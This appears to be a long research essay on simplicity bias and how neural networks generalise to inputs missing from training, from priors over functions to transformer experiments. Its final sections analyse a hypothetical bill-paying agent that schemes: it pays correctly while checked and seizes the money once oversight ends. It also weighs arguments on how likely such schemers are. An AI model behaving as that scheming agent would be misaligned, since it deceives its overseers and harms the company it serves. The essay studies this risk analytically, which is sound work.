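### Three cases on seven bits

In the missing-block example, training covers the inputs with x₁ = +1, and *copy* returns x₂ everywhere. To name the block, we pick one of seven bits and one of two values, which gives 14 options, or 3.8 bits. Before we count c, any single random filling is about 2^68 times less probable than *copy*, but all of them together have 1/14 of its probability. That fraction falls to 1/448 if c is five bits and to about 1/14,000 if c is ten.

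Scattered gaps are very different. Saying which 64 of the 128 inputs were in a random training set takes about 124 bits, so it is cheaper to forget the boundary and write out the whole table. A table of coin flips matches 64 given labels with a probability of 2^(−64). A 20-bit rule has a weight of 2^(−20), so it wins by a factor of 2^44, or nearly 20 trillion, against all such tables combined. (Describing a typical filling as the rule plus 32 exceptions saves a few bits, which brings the factor down to about 2^40.)

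A completion can also follow the rule everywhere except at one untrained input. The exception can fall at any of 64 inputs, and naming one of 128 inputs takes seven bits. Before c is included, all completions with one exception therefore add up to 64/128, or half, of the weight of *copy*. This is true whether the untrained inputs are scattered or form a block.

These sums have a common form. When all conditions of one kind are equally expensive to name, the completions that change behaviour under them have a combined weight, relative to the coherent completion, equal to the share of those conditions that training never met, times 2^(−c). For the missing block:

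| Where the behaviour changes | Conditions of this kind | Never met in training | Combined weight before c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block that fixes one bit | 14 | 1 | 1/14 |
| A block that fixes two bits | 84 | 12 | 1/7 |
| One input | 128 | 64 | 1/2 |
| Two inputs | 8,128 | 2,016 | about 1/4 |

With scattered gaps, the counts in the third column would almost certainly be zero for both kinds of block, and the figures for one or two inputs would stay the same. So on this calculation, scattered training data all but rule out large incoherent regions. They still allow occasional odd answers, but they limit how frequent those can be. If a function breaks the rule on a share ε of inputs, the chance that m random training inputs miss every exception is about (1 − ε)^m, which becomes small once ε is well above 1/m.

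Exceptions are more probable in places that are easier to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, discuss an observer who has seen a long run of black ravens and predicts the next one using a universal prior. The probability of an exception at observation n is at most about 2^(−K(n)), so this observer expects a counterexample more after a round number of ravens than after a random-looking number. In the seven-bit table, an exception at 0000000 would likewise be more probable than one at 0110100. They add that an observer who wasn't sure of the exact count would average over several possibilities, which would flatten the peaks at round numbers.

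The bound on a Bayesian learner's total error also limits the total weight exceptions can have. Hutter showed in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that if the true sequence follows a 20-bit rule and the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, its expected number of errors is at most about 14, even over an endless sequence.

If the training data contain exceptions, the coherent completion loses much of its advantage. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) considers networks with binary weights that have to fit labels, a share ε of which have been flipped at random. The network has to memorise which labels are flipped, and this takes about as many one-bit weights as the number of bits needed to specify them. For 50 flipped labels out of 1,000, that is about 280 bits. With enough data, both the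 smallest network that fits and a network drawn at random from all those that fit have an error close to 2ε(1 − ε) on new labels with the same noise. At 5% noise this is 9.5%, which means that the network departs from the underlying rule on about 5% of new inputs. So a typical network that has memorised exceptions makes new ones at about the same rate, and in this setting choosing the smallest network instead doesn't help.

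### The price of a conditional policy

A *conditional policy* follows one rule on the trained inputs and another where some recognisable feature is present. It has to pay for the boundary, just as the random fillings do, but then it pays for a second rule instead of a list of outputs. If the second rule takes j bits to describe for someone who already knows the first, the policy's weight is

2^(−(k + d + j + c)).

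The relevant length is the length given the first rule, so "do the opposite" is short however complicated the first rule is. In the missing block, *constant* needs one bit to choose between −1 and +1, so before accounting for c it has 1/28 of the weight of *copy*. *Constant* is about 2^63 times as probable as any particular random filling. It is only half as probable as all the random fillings together, at least if c is the same for both.

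The second rule, which applies behind the boundary, is like a fresh draw from the prior over functions, with no training data to narrow it down. If the total weight is the same at every length of second rule, from 0 bits to 64, the typical filling behind the boundary is neither very simple nor completely random. Under the same assumption, changes of behaviour at this boundary have a total weight of 1/14 relative to *copy*. This total includes the roughly six bits needed to specify the second rule's length, which count towards c. Without those bits, each of the 65 possible lengths would contribute 1/14, and together they would outweigh *copy* by more than four to one.

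A boundary takes few bits to specify if the network already computes the feature that marks it. Suppose a network computes 1,000 yes-or-no features of its input, which gives 2,000 possible conditions of one feature and one value. Naming one condition takes 11 bits, so a policy that depends on it starts with a handicap of 2,000 to 1. But if 200 of the conditions never occur in training, the policies built on them have a combined handicap of only 10 to 1, before counting c and the bits needed to specify the second rules. More varied training data raise this combined handicap by leaving fewer conditions out, but more data of the same kind do not.

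The formula applies only if a policy's shortest description is a condition with two rules. *Product*, which returns x₁x₂, changes its behaviour at the edge of the trained region, but its description contains no boundary. Specifying which two input bits to multiply takes 4.4 bits, and specifying which one to copy takes 2.8. If the instructions "multiply" and "copy" are equally long, *product* therefore has a third of the weight of *copy*.

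### Constants, slopes and rules that networks avoid

In the seven-bit cases, the answer depends mostly on the constant c. If c is zero, completions with a few odd exceptions are about as probable as the fully coherent one. If c is ten bits, they hardly matter. The calculation doesn't give c for a neural network, and the choice of universal machine could shift it by more than ten bits.

For a very small system, we can avoid the constants by counting. Fink's three logic gates have 4,096 settings and compute functions of two bits, a and b. Suppose training covers only the inputs with a = 1, and the label is always b. Of the 768 settings that fit, 168 return b everywhere. Another 216 return b when a is 1 and 0 otherwise, and 216 more return b when a is 1 and 1 otherwise. The remaining 168 return b when a is 1 and its opposite when a is 0. Each of the two constant completions therefore accounts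 for 28% of the settings that fit, compared with 22% for the coherent one. This is little evidence about large networks, because there are only two untrained inputs and the prior depends only on the number of 1s in the truth table. But it shows that a bias towards simple functions needn't favour the same rule everywhere.

The slope matters even more than the constant. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK(f)), the random fillings weigh

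2^((1−α)u − α(d+c))

times as much as the coherent completion, and the size of the untrained region no longer cancels. In the missing block with c = 0, the random fillings win once α falls below 0.94. If c is ten bits, the coherent completion still wins at α = 0.9, by about 65 to 1. But in a region of 1,000 inputs with the same boundary cost, the random fillings would win by a factor of 2^88. Mingard and colleagues make the same point about generalisation in general, that a bias even slightly weaker than 2^(−K) has much more trouble with the growing number of complex functions.

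Slopes fitted to other systems were well below 1, but they depend on the units of the complexity score. The flatness of P(K) is a better guide, since stretching the score can't turn an exponential rise into a flat line. A true slope of 0.9 would make P(K) rise about 7,000-fold over 128 bits. The nearly flat curve for the standard seven-bit network seems to rule that out, and the curve for large weights shows what happens when the condition fails. No comparable measurement of P(K) over whole functions exists for large networks. Bushnaq was also unable to prove that the prior of any network architecture matches a prior over programs, so the coin-flip argument might not apply to networks. A network with small weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and probably produces fewer random fillings than the calculation allows.

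The calculation also gives every function with a short description its full weight of 2^(−K). Under the theorem about networks, the weight can't be much higher than that, but the coherent rule's real weight may be far lower. This shortfall cancels if every completion has to compute the same awkward rule on the trained inputs, but not if the rule looks easier there than it does on the whole table. For example, on the trained half of the missing block, *product* is identical to *copy*, which returns the second bit. A network that rarely computes products will settle on *copy*, even if the developers intended *product*.

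Scattered data can make up for this kind of shortfall. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on the five-bit function that returns 1 when the last two bits are equal, which never appeared in 10^8 random draws. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs didn't generalise well, and on parity they did worse than guessing. On the seven-bit versions, networks trained on 100 of the 128 inputs generalised well for both functions. The researchers suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. When a whole block of inputs is missing, extra inputs from outside the block can't help in this way.

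## Experiments that withhold part of the input space

In the comparisons between SGD and random sampling, the inputs missing from training were always scattered. Other researchers have withheld whole blocks of inputs, trained networks in the usual way and looked at what the networks did on those inputs. These experiments test the conclusion of the argument from simplicity directly, since they don't depend on whether SGD resembles random sampling.

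### The lowest-degree function that fits

Abbe and colleagues train a network on the inputs outside the block until it gets them right, then test it inside the block. The network has plenty of data and no training error, so its behaviour there reflects the architecture and the training method. They call this setting *generalisation on the unseen*.

They describe the results with the *Fourier-Walsh expansion*. If each bit is +1 or −1, we can write any function of the bits in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

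Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The weight on a product is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that product. The *degree* of a product is the number of bits in it. The *degree profile* of a function lists the sum of its squared weights at each degree, starting with the highest. For the majority vote it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. We compare two profiles starting at the highest degree, and a lower degree counts only if all the higher ones are tied.

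The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the function with the lowest profile among those that fit the training data. It is unique because if two functions tied, their average would also fit and have a lower profile than either.

Suppose x₁ is +1 throughout training and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. Removing x₁ from both products lowers the degree of each by one without changing any training output, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x₂ + x₃x₄. A network that learns this interpolator ignores x₁. On the withheld inputs, where x₁ is −1, the target is −(x₂ + x₃x₄), so the network returns the negative of the target. Of the three completions *copy*, *product* and *constant*, the degree rule selects *copy*, the only one with no weight at degree 2.

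Abbe and colleagues tested the rule on an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can draw on every other, with inputs of 15 bits. One target was x₀x₁, and training withheld every input with both of those bits at −1, a quarter of the total and more than 8,000 inputs. On the remaining inputs, x₀x₁ equals x₀ + x₁ − 1. Averaged over ten runs, the function the transformer learned was very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which equals −3 on every withheld input, where the target is +1. The learned function's weight on x₀x₁ was close to zero, whereas it would have been about 0.75 if the network had given random ±1 outputs on the withheld inputs.

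### A majority vote with one combination missing

Their example with three voters is less obvious. Voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 during training, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero there, and we can add any multiple of it to the majority function without changing a trained output. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the degree-3 product and leaves

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

Setting x₁ and x₂ to −1 reduces the polynomial to 2x₃ − 1. The true majority there is always −1, but the polynomial gives −3 when the third vote is −1 and +1 when it is +1. Its sign therefore follows the third vote instead of the majority, so it is wrong on half of the block.

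### Proofs for simple models, experiments for transformers

Abbe and colleagues have proofs only for models much simpler than a transformer. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain fully connected network.)

| Model | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Proof | Minimum-degree interpolator, in the limit of many features and many input bits |
| Diagonal and two-layer linear networks | Proof for linear targets with one frozen bit | The frozen bit is ignored if the starting weights are small enough |
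| Deeper linear networks | Conjecture, with experiments | The same |
| Encoder-only transformer | Experiments | Very close to the minimum-degree interpolator |
| MLP with four hidden layers, two-layer mean-field network | Experiments | A "leaky" version that keeps some weight on higher degrees |

A random-features model keeps its first layer at random values and trains only the weights that combine that layer's outputs.

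1. With d input bits, a random feature contains any given product of k bits with a squared weight of about d^(−k).
2. To build a term of degree k from such features, the trained weights need a sum of squares of about d^k.
3. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit.
4. As d grows, that solution replaces every product with a lower-degree one wherever the data allow it. With 15 bits, a degree-1 term costs about 15 and a degree-3 term about 3,400.

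The proof assumes that the target depends on only a few of the bits and that the activation function produces every degree strongly enough. ReLU produces odd degrees above 1 only weakly, so a degree-3 term is about as hard to learn as a degree-4 one. Abbe and colleagues trained ReLU features on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen at +1. The model replaced the first product with x₁x₂, as the rule predicts, but put equal weight on x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. These two terms cancel when x₀ is −1, so this part of the learned function is zero throughout the withheld block.

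*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proves a bound for transformers that favours low-degree targets. The bound applies to an idealised learner that finds low-sharpness solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

### Blends of two rules

A leaky network mixes the two completions. If it learns (1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂ while x₁ is frozen at +1, its output in the block, where x₁ = −1, is (1 − 2α)x₂. This is *copy* at reduced strength when α is below 0.5, zero when α is 0.5, and has the sign of *product* when α is above 0.5.

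Abbe and colleagues found values of α near 0.5 in transformers that had no explicit information about position and used a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. With 16 input bits, a target of x₀x₁ and x₀ frozen, the average α was 0.55, so the two rules nearly cancelled in the block. With x₁ frozen instead, the average was −0.02. Two of the eight placements they tried gave values near 0.5, and the rest gave 0.15 or less. When they restored the position information, the largest value fell to 0.17. They have no explanation for the dependence on placement.

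### Low degree against short description

One of their transformer experiments sets degree against description length. The target takes 15 bits in a ring, multiplies each group of three neighbours and adds up the 15 products. A short loop describes all of this. The block contains the inputs whose first three bits are all −1. There the minimum-degree interpolator keeps 14 of the products and replaces x₀x₁x₂ with

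x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1.

This function has a longer description than the target, because a program for it needs the same loop plus an exception, but the transformer learned it anyway. In the block, the replaced product should be −1, but the substitute is 7. This gap of 8 on one-eighth of the inputs gives an overall mean squared error of 64/8 = 8, close to the 8.14 that Abbe and colleagues measured. They then added a penalty for any change in the output when the bits were shuffled, and the error fell to 0.95.

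Abbe and colleagues call the degree rule a form of Occam's razor, but think that description length would often be a better measure of simplicity for reasoning tasks. The ring result is evidence against the expectation that a network will find the shortest program behind its training data. The network learned a longer rule even though the symmetric rule also fit the data.

### The same data with a different architecture

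In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two-bit parity, again withholding (−1, −1). In all five runs, default transformers got 100% of the seen inputs right and 0% of the unseen ones. Judged by their yes-or-no outputs, they had learned AND, a simple function that returns +1 only if both bits are +1.

Ma and colleagues then added a mask to the attention layers. The mask was a table of trainable numbers, initially set to let the two relevant bits interact and to suppress most other interactions. Transformers with this mask scored 100% on both seen and unseen inputs. When they instead built the same pattern into the starting values of the ordinary attention weights, the score on unseen inputs stayed at 0% because training erased the pattern.

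On three-bit majority, default transformers got 60% of the unseen inputs right, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. The sign of the minimum-degree polynomial would get 50%. On a task with cyclic groups of three bits, one of the special initialisations averaged 59%, with a standard deviation of 41 points. With a spread that wide, runs that differ only in their random seed must be filling in the unseen inputs quite differently. The mask raised accuracy on unseen inputs to 100% and 99% on the two tasks.

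The masks also helped with scattered gaps. After training on 3% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, default transformers multiplied 6.5% of the remaining pairs correctly, while masked transformers multiplied 77.5% correctly. But Ma and colleagues designed each mask around the structure of the correct answer, which a developer can't do without knowing which inputs ought to interact in the block.

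A bias that helps on one task may be useless on another. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, trained networks to move or rotate coloured shapes, using four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and action. On the combination farthest from the training set, an MLP, a convolutional network and a transformer produced no correct images. A network built to copy whole rows and columns of pixels scored 100% on that combination when the task was to move the shapes, but failed when it was to rotate them.

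Standard transformers sometimes recover an entry of a rule's table that was withheld from training. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned a rule even though the training loss skipped every place where one entry applied. Accuracy on that entry reached 100% in the best cases, and the researchers found an exact XOR computation in the weights. The paper attributes this to indirect learning from the outputs that training did cover. The task is therefore easier than filling in a block of inputs about which training carries no information.

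### An AND function that the degree rule gets wrong

The strongest evidence against degree as the right measure for transformers comes from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). The target was the AND of 20 bits. Half of the training examples were all ones, and the other half had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 positions, so the last five bits were always 1. At test time, the single 0 was among those last five.

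The minimum-degree interpolator doesn't depend on bits that never varied, so it would return 1 for every test input that contains a 0. The transformer got 100% of the test inputs right.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjecture that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. AND takes one line, in which an attention layer checks for a 0 anywhere in the input. Ignoring the last five positions would take extra code. An MLP has separate weights for each position, so checking all positions is no simpler than checking only the first 15, and the researchers report that the result does not hold for MLPs.

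Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input bit matters to the target. They trained transformers on a product of four bits with one bit frozen. With no other bits in the input, the transformers almost recovered the true product. When they added a few irrelevant bits, the transformers learned the lower-degree function. The reply is reasonable, although their evidence is about products of bits, not AND. The AND experiment also used only 16 different training inputs, far fewer than the tests of the degree rule used.

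Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found a failure that doesn't depend on irrelevant bits being absent. They kept the target x₁x₂ but let every input be −1, 0 or 1, and they trained only on cases where x₁ or x₂ is 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. With 15 inputs, 13 of them irrelevant, the transformer instead ended very close to

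(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2,

which has degree 4. The formula looks complicated, but we can evaluate it on all nine combinations of x₁ and x₂, and it always equals the smaller of the two numbers. On the combinations left out of training, the candidates compare as follows.

| x₁, x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Minimum degree | Learned by the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
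| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

"Return the smaller number" is a coherent completion that is very short in English but complex when measured by degree, whereas the function that the transformer learned on the ring of bits was simple by degree but complex to describe in English. Both times the network filled the withheld block with a recognisable rule, but neither degree nor ordinary description length would have predicted both rules.

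Pushkin and colleagues proved the degree rule for inputs other than ±1 in two kinds of random-features models. One has extremely small random weights, and the other encodes its inputs as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. They conclude that the cases where degree determines which function the model learns are special.

### Longer sequences

Inputs longer than any in training also form a missing block. Abbe and colleagues study a version with a fixed number of bits, where training includes only inputs with at most r bits equal to −1. The target is parity, written as the product of all k bits. If r is 1, the function

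x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k − (k − 1)

fits, since it gives +1 when no bit is −1 and −1 when one bit is. With two bits at −1 it gives −3, where the answer is +1, and each further −1 takes it down by another 2. In general, there is always exactly one function of degree r or less that fits, and its mean squared error is larger than the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For 15 bits and r = 6, that number is 3,003, so the error exceeds nine million. An MLP trained on 15-bit parity did put less weight on the full product and more on low-degree terms as the researchers lowered r.

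Zhou and colleagues tested transformers on inputs longer than those in training. The transformers were accurate on longer inputs for four tasks that have short RASP-L programs: counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence with no repeats. A transformer trained to count over sequences of up to 60 numbers was almost perfect at 150. The transformers failed on longer inputs for addition, parity and copying with repeats, which have no simple RASP-L program. For addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more symbols longer than in training.

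The format of the answer also affected the results. In one format, the transformer output a running parity after each 1 in the input, with labels to keep track of positions, so each step needed only the previous result and the next 1. Every run trained with this format on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. Finding the most frequent symbol was already easy, and a scratchpad that needed a longer program made the results worse.

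The short program for parity needs a loop, which a transformer that answers in one pass doesn't have. So if simplicity explains these results, it has to be measured in something like a programming language built from operations the transformer can perform.

Later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more formal language of counting programs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any function with a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that this guarantee assumes an idealised learning procedure. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) links length generalisation to simplicity. A transformer may be able to compute a function outside C-RASP at each length, but it needs more units or larger weights as the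 length grows, so a learner that favours simple solutions won't generalise to longer inputs.

The predictions hold up well in experiments. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns that can be expressed in C-RASP and fell steadily for the others, and the trend was the same across random seeds. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework known, but adds that no general procedure can compute how long the training sequences need to be.

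*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that if any learner can guarantee correct answers at all lengths after training up to some finite length, then so can one that always picks the least complex program that fits the training data. This learner is too slow to run in general, and the paper uses it to avoid analysing SGD.

### Real-valued inputs

When inputs are real numbers and x₁ is always 1 in training, the weight on x₁ has the same effect as a constant term, so the training data don't determine how to divide the output between the two. Pushkin and colleagues trained a random-features model with ReLU units to output a constant 1, with x₁ fixed at 1 and the other inputs varying. It learned roughly 0.56 + 0.43x₁, which gives 0.13 at x₁ = −1, even though every training output was 1. With a sigmoid activation, the model's output was almost exactly 1 everywhere.

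Other experiments test inputs outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that along any direction from the origin, a ReLU network's output becomes a straight line almost as soon as the input leaves that range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and saw the same in networks of other widths and depths, where straight lines fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99. If a network trained on x² for inputs up to 4 kept the slope it had reached there, it would predict 64 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

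A network extrapolates even a linear target reliably only if the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They compare such training data to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

How a network extends beyond its training data depends heavily on its activation function. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that tanh networks level off at a constant, while ReLU networks grow without limit. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is harder to predict. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other. They argue that a network is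 reliably right outside its training data only if it computes the same kind of function as the process that generated the data. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this view, since tanh networks extrapolated well only when the target was a tanh function.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, such as noisy photographs or sketches of familiar objects, the predictions moved towards a single constant. This constant was usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

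Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signal inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the directions that the trained weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constant terms then dominate the output, and in trained networks they add up to roughly the best constant guess. This is compatible with the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, because they made the inputs larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image looked like. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network.

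This pattern resembles the completion *constant*, which needed extra bits for its boundary in the idealised calculation. Here the network seems to need almost nothing extra to produce a gradual boundary, because an unfamiliar input weakens the signal without any separate test for unfamiliarity. Kang and colleagues used this pattern to make networks more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. They trained the networks with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that the best constant choice was to abstain.

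### When more data changes the rule

In all these experiments the competing rules fit the training data equally well. Often, though, a simple rule fits most of the data and a more complex one fits more of it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule p and then corrects its mistakes, at a total cost of

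L(p) + N × (average excess bits per label),

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and N is the number of training examples. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. Colour is cheaper until N reaches 900/0.2 = 4,500, and after that shape is cheaper.

To test this, Marty and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits to be classified as smaller or greater than 5. Colour gave an easy but unreliable clue. Every image also carried a watermark in one column of pixels, taken from a bank of arbitrary patterns that differed between sources of data. They added noise to vary how well each of the three features predicted the label. To estimate L(p) for each feature, they trained networks on data where only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra errors the networks made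 before learning it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

As the datasets grew, networks switched from colour to shape at close to the predicted size. Where the watermark predicted the label better than shape did, they later switched from shape to the watermark, and a larger bank of patterns delayed this switch. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were gradual, with networks using both features for a while, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

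Marty and colleagues measured the simplicity of each feature on its own, then predicted which one the networks would rely on when the features were available together. The measure comes from the networks themselves, but the prediction could have failed, so this is not the trivial simplicity that Carlsmith warns about. More data can also make networks perform worse on new sources. Shape works on digits from any source, but with enough data the networks came to rely on the watermarks, which are useless on a new source.

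When a whole block is missing, every completion that fits the training data perfectly has zero excess loss, so the rule with the shortest description is preferred regardless of the number of training examples, N. A few examples from inside the block would change which rule is preferred. If *product* takes 10 bits more to describe than *copy*, and each counterexample adds 5 bits to the total for *copy*, then three counterexamples are enough to give *product* the lower total.

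## Whether a coherent policy is the simple completion

The networks in those experiments returned labels and numbers, but for AI safety, premise 4 matters most when a system acts, because its completion is then a way of behaving. For example, developers might train an agent to pay a company's bills using payments that they can check and reverse. They can't train it on real chances to send the company's money away permanently, so those situations form a missing block.

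### Four ways the agent could continue

- A applies the trained rule everywhere. The agent makes the payments that the company asked for, whatever the situation.
- B follows one objective that happens to produce the trained behaviour during training and different behaviour elsewhere. Say the agent aims to control as much money as possible in the long run. While people check its work and can retrain it, the best way to keep its access is to pay the bills correctly. Once it can take the money for good, it does.
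- C is a conditional policy with an unrelated second rule. The agent pays as asked unless the account holds over a billion dollars, which never happened in training. In that case it pays whoever comes first in the alphabet.
- D is incoherent. The agent pays as asked in the situations that training covered, and elsewhere its payments follow no rule shorter than a list of them.

All four do equally well in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the ambiguity between A and B. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. An agent trained in such an environment may competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

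B doesn't have to involve any strategy. An agent whose objective is "no supplier complains" might also pay every bill correctly in training and behave differently once it finds another way to prevent complaints. Such an objective is a *proxy* for the intended one. A scheming agent, by contrast, behaves well in training because it expects to benefit later.

### What each completion costs to describe

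The table adds up description lengths in bits, using made-up numbers to show how the parts combine. It leaves out the general knowledge and planning ability the agent needs to do its job, since all four completions require those. B is the scheming version, and D assumes 1,000 untrained situations with two possible actions in each.

| Part of the description | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
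| Naming the trained rule or the objective | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Reasoning about training and later opportunities | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Saying where behaviour changes | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| The instruction to switch | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour after the switch | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 71 | 1,051 |

If each extra bit halves the prior probability, A is about 1,000 times as probable as B, and B is 2^1,011 times as probable as any single version of D. Small changes to the numbers can reverse the order of A and B. With 5 bits for the objective and 10 for the reasoning, B would be about 33,000 times as probable as A. No reasonable change would put a single version of D ahead of either. There are enough versions of D behind this one boundary to offset the length of their lists, but together they are still only about one two-millionth as probable as A. Premise 4 therefore holds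 when the alternative is incoherent behaviour, but we can't tell from simplicity alone whether to expect A or B.

B has no entry for the boundary because the agent works out in each situation which action serves its objective, and that action is different where oversight ends. B instead needs an objective, enough knowledge of its situation to recognise that people are checking and could retrain it, and some reasoning each time it acts. That reasoning takes computing time as well as description length, and the table shows only the length. Most of these requirements don't apply to an agent with a proxy objective, because it doesn't have to think about training at all.

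The 20 bits for reasoning are the most uncertain entry. An agent that follows A must also plan, and it probably has to know about auditors and account limits to do its job. If one general planner can serve any objective, planning to "pay the bills for now" adds almost nothing to the description. But the entry could be thousands of bits if the network has to learn this kind of reasoning as a separate skill.

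### A short program whose outputs look irregular

A policy's program can be much shorter than its table of outputs. In chess, for example, computers have solved every ending with seven or fewer pieces, and the resulting tables take up many terabytes even after compression. A program of a few pages, containing the rules and an exhaustive search, can regenerate these tables, but their Lempel-Ziv complexity would still be very high.

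B could get a high score for the same reason. Whether the agent pays honestly depends on who is watching, how much money is within reach and whether anyone could reverse the transfer. If we listed its payments by situation, they would switch between honest and dishonest at points that look irregular, and an experimenter who saw only the list might mistake B for D.

The seven-bit experiments, where random networks almost never produced functions with high Lempel-Ziv scores, are therefore weak evidence that networks avoid policies like B because they depend on search. A depends on search too when the company's requests need planning, and small random networks can't plan at all. A reader commenting on the essay by Belrose and Pope agrees that the prior counts against deception, since most policies are not effective deceivers, but argues that anyone asking about a powerful AI system is already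 assuming that training has produced the ability to plan and deceive. That assumption leaves open what the system uses the ability for.

### Counting goals

One well-known argument for expecting B doesn't involve simplicity. A non-scheming system needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find a schemer.

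Belrose and Pope object that the same counting argument would "prove" that networks always overfit. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, while one that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function. Yet the network in their four-digit addition example generalised. The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more of the functions that overfit, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better.

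They trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it, and the post argues that the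 same is true of "a random goal".

A commenter replied that AI systems allow a definite procedure, which is to consider every possible setting of an enormous transformer's weights. The commenter argued that some settings would give a superintelligence, and that surely only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author answered with an analogy to DNA. Only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. An outcome can therefore occupy a small share of the space and still be likely if a selection process favours it.

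The DNA reply is good if training resembles evolution, but weaker to the extent that premise 2 is true. If SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their share of parameter space, then we need to know that share. It comes from the distribution that engineers use to initialise the weights, so we don't need a principle of indifference. The commenter's "surely" is still a guess, because nobody has measured the share of friendly systems among capable ones.

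### Functions, algorithms and parameter settings

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count functions. Counting functions does predict overfitting, Hubinger argued, so we should instead count algorithms, meaning the programs that compute the functions.

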